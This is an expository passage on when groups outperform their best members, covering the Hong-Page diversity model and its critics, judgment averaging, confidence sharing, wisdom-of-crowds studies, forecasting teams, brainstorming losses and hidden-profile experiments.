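In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page modeled how people build on each other's partial solutions. The model represents the possible solutions to a problem as positions on a ring, each with a value. The searchers are simple computer rules that look for the highest value. Each searcher checks positions at certain distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads higher. In a group, the next searcher starts where the last one stopped, and they keep taking turns until none of them can improve on the current position.

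A ring of seven positions can show how this works. The values, in order, are 30, 40, 10, 50, 60, 20 and 70, and position 1 follows position 7. One searcher looks one position ahead, another looks two ahead and a third looks three ahead. The table gives the value each searcher ends up at.

| Start | Value there | One-step | Two-step | Three-step | One-step and two-step together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
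| 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 4 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| 6 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 7 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Average | 40.0 | 57.1 | 52.9 | 64.3 | 70.0 |

The three-step searcher is clearly the best of the three on its own, but the two weaker ones together always find the highest value. From position 1, the one-step searcher moves to position 2 and gets stuck, because position 3 is worse. The two-step searcher then moves to position 4, where it also gets stuck. The one-step searcher can now move to position 5, and from there the two-step searcher reaches position 7.

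Working alone from position 1, these two would have stopped at 40 and 30, however much time they had. In this model, then, the group solves a problem that neither member could solve from the same starting point. The letters-to-numbers experiments include no such problem.

Hong and Page used much larger rings, with 2,000 positions and random values between 0 and 100. Each searcher had three different step lengths, which it tried in a fixed order. With steps of up to 12 positions there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible searchers, and with steps of up to 20 there are 6,840. Hong and Page ranked all the searchers by how well they did alone, then compared a group of the best with a group of the same size drawn at random. These are the averages over 50 runs.

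| | Best searchers together | Random searchers together |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of 10, steps up to 12 | 92.6 | 94.5 |
| Groups of 20, steps up to 12 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| Groups of 10, steps up to 20 | 93.5 | 96.1 |

The random groups won each time, although their members were weaker individually. Hong and Page argue that this happened because the best searchers resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* (2023) adds that random groups tend to be more varied than groups of experts when the values rise and fall sharply from place to place and when there are many possible ways to search.

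In this model, choosing searchers at random instead of by ability also lowers a group's average ability very little. In one typical run, the best of the 1,320 searchers averaged 87.3 alone and the worst averaged 84.3. The gap between the best and the worst is far larger among people trying to prove a theorem.

### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Page later named "Diversity Trumps Ability". It concerns a finite set of possible solutions with a single best one, and it makes these assumptions about the solvers:

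- A solver never moves to a worse solution, and starting again from its own stopping point gets it no further.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool would move on from it.
- One solver in the pool has a higher average than all the others.

As on the ring, a group can stop only at a solution where all its members are stuck. The theorem compares two groups of equal size. The first is drawn at random from the pool of solvers, with repeats allowed. The second consists of the best solvers from a much larger draw made in the same way. With probability one, there are sizes for the groups and the larger draw at which the first group does better than the second.

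The proof is short. A large enough random group will include a copy of every solver in the pool, so wherever one member is stuck, another can continue, and the group always reaches the best solution. If the second draw is large enough, the top solver will turn up so often that copies of it fill the elite group. These copies all get stuck in the same places, so the group does no better than one copy, which sometimes fails.

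The theorem compares a diverse group with a group of the most able people, and it is often described as showing that the diverse group wins. In the proof, the group of top performers is a single solver repeated many times, while the random group includes that same solver along with everyone else. A group of different top performers might be much harder to beat than any one of them.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

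The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. Her counterexample has four possible solutions, two of which are equally good. One solver moves from the first of these to the second, and another moves back, so the group makes no progress even though someone is always willing to move, as the theorem requires. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value repairs the theorem. In Thompson's view, the repaired theorem amounts to the unsurprising observation that a group that always succeeds does better than a member who sometimes fails.

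She also objected to the proof's use of copies of the same solver. Her illustration of the proof draws 50 solvers at random from a pool of six, with repeats, and compares them with the best 50 out of 10,000 draws. An employer can't hire 50 people from six applicants. Real people who think alike can also divide the work, while ten copies of one house-painting program would all paint the same wall.

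*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) extends this criticism. It lists the theorem's explicit and hidden assumptions and shows that diversity need not win if some of the technical ones are dropped. Without copies, and with other assumptions that he considers more realistic, Romaniega proves a theorem of the same form in which ability wins. He also notes that the original assumptions have an odd consequence, that the random group always agrees unanimously on the correct solution. He reads the theorem as needing somebody who can improve on the answer where the others fail, which he counts as a kind of ability.

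Thompson's other main point was that the theorem does not explain the simulation. The theorem requires that some searcher can find a higher value from any position except the best one, but on a large random ring everyone can get stuck at the second-highest value. With 2,000 positions and steps of up to 20, searchers who reach that value are all stuck unless the highest value lies within the next 20 positions, which has a probability of about 1%. The theorem therefore does not apply to about 99% of such rings, so it can't be the reason the random groups won.

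Thompson reproduced Hong and Page's simulation and got the same result, but she credited randomness, which often improves algorithms, instead of diversity. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing two searchers' lists of steps place by place. When Thompson assembled groups that were as diverse as possible by this measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She argued that they should have done better if diversity were the cause.

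Romaniega mentions replies to Thompson by Kuehn (2017) and Singer (2019), and says that the replies to her concentrate on the simulation. There is a good case against her on this point, and her own data support it. Three of the ten best searchers in her run used the same three step lengths, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders. They get stuck in exactly the same places, yet Hong and Page's measure rates two of them as completely different from each other. Her ten best searchers had only 10 different step lengths between them, while the ten in her sample random group had 19 of the possible 20. (A random group of ten would have about 16 on average.)

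A group stops only at a position higher than every position its members can reach in one step, so a group with more step lengths has fewer places to get stuck. Having more step lengths is diversity in an ordinary sense. Thompson's test shows that Hong and Page measured it badly, which is a less serious fault than the one she alleged.

None of this shows that organisations should generally prefer diverse people to able ones. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) re-examined models of this type in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that the models do not reliably show whether, or when, diversity beats ability.

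### Passing the best member in the model

Random and elite groups both beat the best single searcher, so the dispute over which does better is less important to the question of whether a group can outdo its best member. In Hong and Page's typical run, the best searcher scored 87.3 alone, the ten best scored 93.2 together and ten random ones scored 94.7. Most of the improvement came from having ten different searchers, and choosing them at random added only 1.5 points.

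But the lone searcher in this comparison gets only one starting point and stops at its first dead end. If it could start from ten random positions, one for each member of the group, and keep the best result, it would probably outscore both groups. Each of its dead ends is higher than at least three other random values, so the best of ten should be at least about as good as the best of 40 random values. That best value averages 97.6, which is higher than either group scored.

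Whether this counts against groups depends on whether the problem can be started from a different point. An engineer can start over and may well arrive at a different design, but a river-crossing puzzle always starts with everybody on the same bank. On the seven-position ring, if the search has to start at position 1, neither of the two weaker searchers ever gets past 40 alone.

Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, examined a similar choice in simulations and with human participants. People either worked in a chain, each starting from the previous person's solution, or worked independently, with the group keeping the best result. Which method did better depended on the complexity of the problem and on how much freedom each person had to change the solution, which they treat as an aspect of skill. Building on someone else's work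 saves effort, but it also commits people to a starting point that may not lead to a good solution.

Larson, who had joined Tindale in disputing the classroom results, also used a computer model. *Deep diversity and strong synergy* (2007) concerns how differences in members' problem-solving strategies affect a group's performance compared with that of its best member, the standard for strong synergy.

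LiCalzi and Surucu worked out mathematically when two solvers succeed although neither could be sure of succeeding alone. In their example, six solutions with values from 1 to 6 lie in a grid of three rows:

| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 |

One solver can explore only along a row, so from solution 1 he finds 2 and stops. His partner sees connections down the columns, from 1 to 3 and from 4 to 5. Together they can go from 1 down to 3, along the row to 4, down to 5 and along the row to 6, the best solution. If she could connect 2 with 4 but not 4 with 5, they would both get stuck at 4, which is still better than either could reach alone.

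LiCalzi and Surucu then drew pairs of solvers at random, leaving out anyone who could see the whole space. With three possible solutions, two such solvers are certain to find the best one, wherever they start, in 6 of the 16 equally likely pairings, or 37.5%. With five solutions the figure is about 48%, and it approaches 100% as the number of solutions grows. A larger problem is easier for a pair in this version of the model because it also gives the solvers more ways of connecting solutions. When LiCalzi and Surucu assumed less creative solvers, even a very large team could fail, and when they assumed that members tended to think alike, the team had to be larger to succeed.

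All these models also assume that solvers can hand over a partial solution without difficulty, and that everyone correctly judges which of two solutions is better. The letters-to-numbers task comes close to meeting both conditions, since the group shares a written record and receives reliable feedback. A half-finished proof is harder to hand over, because the next person has to understand it and may not be able to tell whether it will work until somebody has finished it.

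## Combining estimates and judgments

In the experiments described so far, groups gained because somebody could recognise a right answer or tell that one partial solution was better than another. When people estimate the length of a river or next year's inflation, no member can prove a figure right, but the group can still do better than its members because their errors partly cancel. If a river is 500 km long and two people guess 450 and 530, their average of 490 is closer than either guess, although neither has learned anything or persuaded the other.

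### When an average beats the better judge

Suppose two judges make independent errors and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The variance of each judge's errors is then the average squared error, a for the better judge and b for the other. Adding two independent errors adds their variances, and halving the sum divides its variance by four, so the error of the average guess has a variance of (a + b)/4. This is less than a only if b is less than 3a.

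The square root of the variance gives a judge's typical error. If the better judge is typically off by 10 km, averaging helps as long as the other judge is typically off by less than 17.3 km. If the other judge is typically off by 15 km, the average is typically off by 9.0 km. If the other judge is typically off by 20 km, the average is typically off by 11.2 km, so the better judge would do better alone.

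The better judge should instead have given the partner less weight. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derived the same threshold and compared plain averaging with weights that reflect each judge's accuracy. For judges who are off by 10 and 20 km, the ideal weights are 80% and 20%, and the weighted estimate is off by 8.9 km. Ideal weighting always beats the better judge, however bad the other one is, but it requires the judges to know how accurate they are. If two judges are both off by 10 km, and one wrongly believes that their own error variance is a third of the other's, the weighted estimate is off by 7.9 km, compared with 7.1 km for a plain average.

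Relying on the better judge also requires knowing who that is. With typical errors of 10 and 20 km, the plain average is less accurate than the better judge, but someone who follows one judge must choose correctly about 92% of the time to match the average's squared error. In *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) derived a general condition for any number of judges, biased or not, and concluded that a weighted average is almost always a better choice than the single best member, unless it is certain who that is. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes a compromise for judges with track records, which is to average only the few with the best ones.

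Averaging helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. If the errors of the judges who are off by 10 and 15 km have a correlation of 0.5, their average is off by 10.9 km instead of 9.0, and it no longer beats the better judge. With the same correlation between equally good judges, averaging even an unlimited number of them removes only half of the error variance. For this reason, Davis-Stober and colleagues found, the most useful person to add to a crowd is the one whose judgments differ most from everyone else's, who may not be the most skilled.

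### Sharing confidence about a faint signal

People who talk to each other can combine their judgments more flexibly than by averaging, because they can say how sure they are each time. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested whether this helps on a task with no arguments to exchange. Two people each saw two very brief displays of six striped patches. In one display, one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person had to say which display contained it. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision, and then they learned the right answer.

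Bahrami and colleagues measured each person's sensitivity by how steeply their answers changed as the difference in contrast grew. Someone with twice the sensitivity has half the typical error. The researchers then compared four models of how a pair with sensitivities s1 and s2 might reach a joint answer. The table applies each model to two invented pairs whose stronger member has a sensitivity of 1.

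| What the pair does | Joint sensitivity | Weaker member at 0.8 | Weaker member at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin when they disagree | (s1 + s2)/2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Learns who is better and follows that person | the larger of s1 and s2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shares confidence | (s1 + s2)/√2 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Shares what each saw and how reliable it is | √(s1² + s2²) | 1.28 | 1.04 |

The formula for sharing confidence assumes that a person's confidence is the contrast they perceived divided by their typical error, which makes everyone's confidence equally noisy. When a pair adds the two members' confidence, counting it as positive for one display and negative for the other, the signals add up to s1 + s2 while the noise grows by a factor of √2. The pair beats its stronger member only if (s1 + s2)/√2 is larger than the stronger member's sensitivity, so the weaker member needs more than √2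 − 1, or about 41%, of that sensitivity.

The first pair in the table is above this threshold and gains 27% by sharing confidence. The second is below it and loses 8%, even though both members report their confidence accurately. Confidence combines how strong the signal looked with how good the person's eyesight is, and the partner can't separate the two. Partners who could separate them would use the ideal weights from the previous section and never lose by working together. Plain averaging of what the two people saw has the strictest requirement, which is that the weaker member must have at least 58% of the stronger one's sensitivity (the same condition as b < 3a).

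The results matched the confidence model. In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar ability did significantly better than their better member. In the second, which had 11 pairs, Bahrami and colleagues secretly added visual noise to some displays. Pairs still did better than their better member when both members had the same amount of noise, but not when only one had it. When the weaker member's sensitivity was below 40% of the stronger member's, the pair usually did worse than the stronger member alone.

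In the third experiment, the partners could see each other's choices but could not communicate anything else. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide. They learned the right answer after every trial, so they could have worked out who was better, but they did no better than the more sensitive member. In the fourth experiment, pairs could talk but never learned the right answers, and they again beat their better member. This is strong synergy without the feedback that groups receive in the letters-to-numbers task. Bahrami and colleagues identified the better member from the same experiment, which if anything sets the benchmark too high.

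Talking doesn't always help with visual tasks, however. *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* describes an experiment with more realistic images, in which pairs who could communicate made many more errors than people working alone.

### Following the more confident person

If pairs gain by sharing confidence, they may not need to talk. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, had 38 people do the same kind of visual task alone and rate their confidence in each answer. He matched them by ability into 19 pairs who never met, adjusted the ratings so that nobody was generally more confident than anyone else, and took the more confident person's answer on each trial. In 18 of the 19 pairs, the answers chosen this way were more accurate than the better member's own. Taking the answer of the most confident of three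 people raised accuracy further, from 69.9% to 71.9%.

Koriat then tried the rule on pairs of irregular lines and shapes, asking people which line was longer or which shape was larger. He deliberately included many items that most people get wrong.

| Percentage of correct answers | Better member overall | Other member | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint target | 67.8 | 67.0 | 69.9 |
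| Lines, most people right | 81.6 | 80.6 | 85.0 |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3 | 84.6 | 86.7 |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1 | 24.1 | 22.5 |

On the misleading items, choosing the more confident member's answer each time was less accurate than relying on either member alone. Koriat proposes that people's confidence depends on how strongly the clues that come to mind agree, and most people think of the same clues. People are therefore more confident in popular answers, which are usually but not always right. When two people disagree, the more confident one is probably right about whether the capital of Norway is Oslo or Copenhagen, but probably wrong about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney.

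A group can't avoid the rule's errors by using it only on fair questions, because it would have to know which questions are misleading. In the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, a good argument could overcome a confident majority, but people can offer little argument about which of two lines looks longer.

Koriat also had 50 people answer the line and shape questions twice, a week apart, and took each person's more confident answer. On the items that most people get right, this raised accuracy only from 81.2% to 82.5%. Two answers from the same person correlated at 0.63, while answers from two different people correlated at 0.02, so a second person adds information that a second attempt by the same person mostly doesn't.

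Koriat's pairs in the visual task were nearly equal in ability, which is where the rule should work best. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, applied it to 29 real pairs whose members were not matched. The rule beat the better member only when the weaker one had more than about 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity. When the two were close in ability (above about 80%), the rule did as well as the pair's joint decisions, but when they were further apart, the joint decisions were better. The partners seem to have noticed whose confidence was a better guide to accuracy, since they followed that person more often. Talking made no measurable difference compared with only seeing each other's confidence ratings.

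### Crowds on an intelligence test

A vote is the simplest way to combine answers from more than two people. In *Crowd IQ*, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012) used answers that British teenagers had given alone on Raven's matrices, a 60-item test in which people choose the missing piece of a pattern from several options. They scored the most popular answer to each item as if one person had taken the test. The average teenager had an IQ of about 100, and crowds of 14 reached about 115. But large crowds scored below their smartest member.

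The vote beat the highest-scoring member in crowds of people with similar scores. This fits the rule that combining works best among equals, but it is partly a result of how Bachrach and colleagues formed the crowds. They sorted people by their scores on the same test, so the best member of a crowd in the 95 to 105 range could not have scored above 105. In one score range, very large crowds did worse than smaller ones, possibly because a popular wrong answer to a hard question outvoted the right one.

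Vercammen, Ji and Burgman (2019), in *The collective intelligence of random small crowds*, ran a similar test on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They paid five cents per item and received 8,093 answers from 221 workers. Taking the most popular of six randomly chosen answers to each item gave a score equivalent to an IQ of about 115.

Vercammen and colleagues compared crowds with their own members using the 50 workers who had answered all 60 items, whose IQs ranged from 69 to 135. They drew 1,000 random groups of each size up to 24. The group's vote reliably beat the average member only in groups of more than six. It never beat the best member, who was identified from the same scores used in the comparison, but the difference between them was not statistically significant at any group size.

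On a broader range of questions, the crowd did less well against individuals. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* found that the crowd's answer ranked, on average, at about the 65th percentile of individual answers. But the crowd did at least slightly better than average on every question, while even the best individuals sometimes did badly.

### Averaging the answers of small groups

The crowds on the intelligence test did not discuss their answers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) studied people who did, at a public event in Buenos Aires with 5,180 participants. Participants first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, they answered all eight alone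 again.

The analysis of the group answers used the 280 groups with complete records. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first guesses. But a single group's answer was no better than the average of its own five members' first guesses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites the experiment as evidence that one-minute discussions improve on independent judgments, but this holds only for the average of several groups' answers.

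Navajas and colleagues found that discussion reduced the error that everyone shared but pushed the groups further apart, which could explain why four group answers are so good when one is unremarkable. To use invented numbers, suppose that before discussion the average guess in a group of five tends to be 8 metres too low, with a variance of 36 between groups, so that its average squared error is 8² + 36 = 100. If discussion halves the shared error to 4 metres but raises the variance to 84, a single group's answer still has an average squared error of 4² + 84 = 100.

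Averaging four groups divides the variance by four but does not change the shared error. The squared error falls to 64 + 9 = 73 for the first guesses and to 16 + 21 = 37 for the group answers. Averaging any number of first guesses could not bring the squared error below 64, the part due to shared error.

A second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement, because averaging people's revised guesses on questions they had not discussed reduced the error by less than 3%. The groups also didn't seem to be applying a simple formula, since their answers were more accurate than those given by seven rules that Navajas and colleagues tried, including taking the median and using the most confident member's guess. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants rated sharing arguments as the main way they had reached agreement, though groups often fail to share what their members know.

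Navajas and colleagues did not compare the groups with their best members, so the experiment shows a gain over pooled individual guesses but doesn't establish strong synergy.

### Forecasting teams

The largest test of teams on questions that nobody could yet answer was a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments of one competitor, the Good Judgment Project. Over two years, its volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams of up to 25, where they could share news and criticise each other's reasoning.

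They scored each forecast with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. These are the average scores in the second year, by how long the question had been open.

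| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained in probability | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained in probability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters, in teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Team members made more accurate forecasts than people who worked alone. In the first year, they were also more accurate than people who worked alone but could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts, so seeing other forecasts doesn't fully explain the teams' advantage. Some of the advantage may have come from extra instruction, because Mellers and colleagues taught the teams how to explain forecasts and give constructive criticism.

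These scores average the accuracy of members' individual forecasts, not the accuracy of a joint team forecast. They show that people forecast better on average in a team than alone, but not whether a team does better than its best member would have done alone.

Mellers and colleagues put the 60 most accurate people from the first year, the superforecasters, into five elite teams. The superforecasters did not fall back towards the average, as they should have if their first-year success had been mostly luck. They also made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members. Selecting good forecasters may matter more than the method of combining their forecasts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that elite crowds' advantage over ordinary ones was much larger than the difference between prediction markets and polls. But all 60 superforecasters worked in teams,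 with none working alone for comparison, so the tournament can't show how much of their success came from teamwork.

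## Why groups often do worse than their members could

Many of the groups described so far fell short of what their members could do. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner proposed a general account of such failures. If we know a group's resources and what its task demands, we can estimate the best result it could achieve, which he called its potential productivity. Steiner thought that groups hardly ever reach it, and *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* gives his account as an equation:

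actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

Process loss has two parts. Coordination loss occurs when members' efforts get in each other's way, and motivation loss occurs when members try less hard than they would alone. The difference matters for proposals such as iterated amplification, because agents that fully cooperate could avoid the losses that come from human motives but would still face any that come from communication.

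### Waiting for a turn to speak

In 1957 Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. He told people to produce as many ideas as possible, the wilder the better, to build on each other's ideas and not to criticise. A year later, Taylor, Berry and Block tested the claim by comparing groups of four with nominal groups, in which four people worked alone and their ideas were pooled, counting duplicates only once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many ideas as the real ones.

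Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four, which all used groups of two. Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why.

The first experiment tested whether group members leave the work to others. Schoolboys in Germany spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected the experimenters to assess their ideas individually, and others expected their ideas to be pooled with three other people's. Individual assessment raised the output of real groups from 23.7 to 32.3 ideas, but it also raised that of nominal groups from 64.7 to 84.3, so the gap between them remained. Nominal groups also had more good ideas (9.5 on average, against 2.5), although their average idea was no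 better.

The next two experiments tested whether fear of criticism explained the groups' poor results. People working alone had about 46 ideas on a topic when nobody was judging them, but only about 26 when they expected judges or fellow students to evaluate them. If fear were the explanation, adding judges should have hurt people working alone more than people in groups, who would already be afraid. Diehl and Stroebe found no significant difference like this, but they had only two real or nominal groups in each condition, so they could easily have missed one.

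The fourth experiment tested whether having to wait for a turn was the problem. Some students sat in separate rooms with four lights, one for each person. A light came on when its owner spoke, and in two conditions students could speak only when all the lights were off.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
|---|---|
| Together in one room | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 37.7 |
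| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms, lights on, free to speak at any time | 102.7 |
| Alone, no lights | 106.0 |

Taking turns cut output by more than half, even when people couldn't hear each other and so had no criticism to fear or discussion to distract them. Each condition had only three sets of four people, but the effect of waiting was large and statistically significant.

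It is less clear why waiting does so much harm. The people in the real groups talked for only 73% of the available time, so they hadn't run out of time to speak. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that a person alone feels obliged to fill the 15 minutes, while a group member can relax and let others talk. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, in *Production blocking and idea generation*, proposed instead that the delay between having an idea and saying it interrupts a person's thinking, and tested this by simulating the delays for individuals at computers. Cooperative agents would escape the loss under the first explanation, but under the second they might not if they had to share a channel that only one could use at a time and could do nothing useful while they waited.

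Mullen and colleagues' 1991 meta-analysis of earlier experiments confirmed that brainstorming groups produce fewer and worse ideas than nominal groups. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them, and when members of the nominal group worked alone instead of in one another's company. Mullen and colleagues thought these patterns fitted social explanations much better than procedural ones such as waiting to speak. But waiting could also explain some of the patterns, because people wait longer in larger groups and may not have to wait at all when they write. Diehl and Stroebe's fourth experiment is better evidence on this point because it varied waiting directly. An audience probably adds to the loss.

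The obvious remedy is to let people write their ideas down. In a 1974 experiment by Street, groups of three had more ideas when each member wrote down their own than when they dictated them to one member. Diehl and Stroebe recommend that people first think of ideas alone and then meet to evaluate them. But in a later review, Stroebe and Diehl concluded that even the most successful remedies only raised group members to the level they would have reached alone.

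These experiments compare a group's output with the pooled output of its members, which is a harder standard than the best member's output alone. In the last experiment, the four people working alone averaged at least 26.5 ideas each, and a real group averaged 55.7 in total. Real groups may therefore have had more ideas than their most productive member would have had alone, even though they lost much of what the other three could have added.

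### Reduced effort

Motivation losses are easier to find in physical work than in brainstorming. In *Social Compensation and the Köhler Effect*, Stroebe, Diehl and Abakoumkin describe Ringelmann's study as the earliest demonstration of these losses. Later experiments found large losses when people pulled on a rope, clapped or shouted together. Diehl and Stroebe argue that people are less tempted to leave brainstorming to others because it takes little effort and they have to stay in the laboratory anyway.

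People also work less when they think the group doesn't need them. In a 1982 experiment, Harkins and Petty had people write uses for an object on cards and drop the cards into a shared box, so nobody could tell who had written what. People who believed each member had a different object wrote more ideas than people who believed everyone had the same one. Kerr and Bruun (1983) found that people who thought they were weak at a task worked less hard when only the best score in the group counted, and people who thought they were strong worked less hard when only the worst score counted.

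These experiments also suggest remedies, such as giving each person a separate part of the work or making it possible to see who did what. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, people also slack less in groups with a strong shared identity, such as sports teams. These findings concern people's motives, so agents that cared only about the group's result would have no reason to hold back effort that could improve it.

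### Facts that only one person knows

A group should have its clearest advantage when its members know different things. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people decide whether a suspect is guilty. Facts A and B are evidence of guilt, facts C, D and E are evidence of innocence, and all five are equally strong.

| | Evidence of guilt | Evidence of innocence |
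|---|---|---|
| First person | A, B | C |
| Second person | A, B | D |
| Third person | A, B | E |
| All three together | A, B | C, D, E |

Each of the three people sees two facts that suggest the suspect is guilty and one that suggests he is innocent, so each concludes that he is guilty. Put together, the facts favour innocence. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Thinking longer would not help, because none of them has all the facts. Voting or comparing confidence would not help either, because they all start with the same wrong answer. But if each person reads out their facts, the group can reach a conclusion that no member could have reached alone.

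Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups pool information that only some members have. Students in groups of four chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read about all these strengths and weaknesses. In others, each member read about all four of A's weaknesses but only two of A's strengths, which were different for each person. In one version of this second setup, each member also read about all four of B's strengths but only one of B's weaknesses. Stasser and Titus warned everyone that the others might have different information, and they collected the descriptions before the discussion.

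Of the 18 groups whose members each had all the information, 83% chose A. Only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information did, although each group's members had together read the same facts. All seven of those successful groups included at least two people who already preferred A. In the version that favoured B, discussion made matters worse by raising support for B from 61% of the students to 75%.

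A group can spend most of a discussion on facts its members already know, even if nobody is biased. If each of four members mentions 30% of the facts they know, a fact known to only one of them has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact known to all four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴).

If members weigh every strength and weakness equally, those in the version that favoured B would have to share more than about 56% of what only they know before A looked better. Each member starts out knowing two strengths and four weaknesses of A (a score of −2), and four strengths and one weakness of B (a score of +3). The other three members know of six more strengths of A and three more weaknesses of B. If they mention a fraction p of these, A's score becomes 6p − 2 and B's becomes 3 − 3p, so A comes out ahead only if p is greater than 5/9. At 30%, B still leads by 2.1 to −0.2.

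This part of the loss comes from communication. It would occur even among perfectly cooperative agents if they could share only some of their information and couldn't tell which parts the others lacked.

*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) further reports that the quality of a group's decision had a correlation of 0.56 with the share of the unshared information it brought up, but only 0.25 with the share of its discussion spent on such information. Bringing each fact up seems to matter more than dwelling on it, though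 correlations can't show that bringing facts up causes better decisions.

*Zoom and its Discontents*, citing the same meta-analysis, reports that groups talking through computers exchanged as much unshared information and made decisions as good as those of groups talking face to face.

### When the facts come out and the group still fails

People can choose wrongly even when they have all the facts, because they tend to give more weight to facts that support a preference they have already formed. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, tested individuals instead of groups. Each participant read partial information about job candidates and then a written discussion in which the speakers exchanged everything they knew. The participants still hardly ever solved the hidden profile. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation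 by Faulmüller and others that the tendency to favor supporting facts would cause almost half of all groups to fail even if they exchanged all their information.

Even cooperative agents who communicate well would show this bias unless they weighed late evidence as heavily as early evidence. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* suggests that people also fail to allow for repetition. If three members each mention the same weakness of A, they have supplied only one fact, but a listener may count it as three.

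Social motives make groups perform even worse. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) told people invented preferences for the other members of their group. Only 28% solved the hidden profile, compared with 61% of people who were told nothing about the others' preferences. In another experiment, when a partner mentioned facts that supported a person's view, that person thought more highly of the partner, which gives everyone a reason to mention such facts.

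A simple remedy is to delay stating preferences. When Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told face-to-face groups to exchange facts first, 40% solved the problem, compared with 7% of groups that stated their preferences first. Nicholson and colleagues list other measures that improved both discussion and decisions, including making groups rank all options and telling members who knows what. They also had success asking groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and explain why. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* found that individuals chose better when they wrote out all the information and organised it by option.

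Encouraging disagreement has had more mixed results. Telling each member to argue for a different candidate brought out more unshared facts but did not improve decisions. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with an appointed devil's advocate made better decisions but also had more personal conflict. The fact-first rule raised the success rate almost sixfold, but most groups still failed at a problem they could have solved by making a list.

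### Failing to follow the best member

Groups can also do worse than their best member by giving everyone's opinion equal weight when some members are more accurate than others. Suppose one of three people is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the other two are right on 60%, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right 74.4% of the time, compared with 80% if the best member decides alone. If the other two are equally accurate, the vote does better than the best member only when each of them is right more than two thirds of the time.

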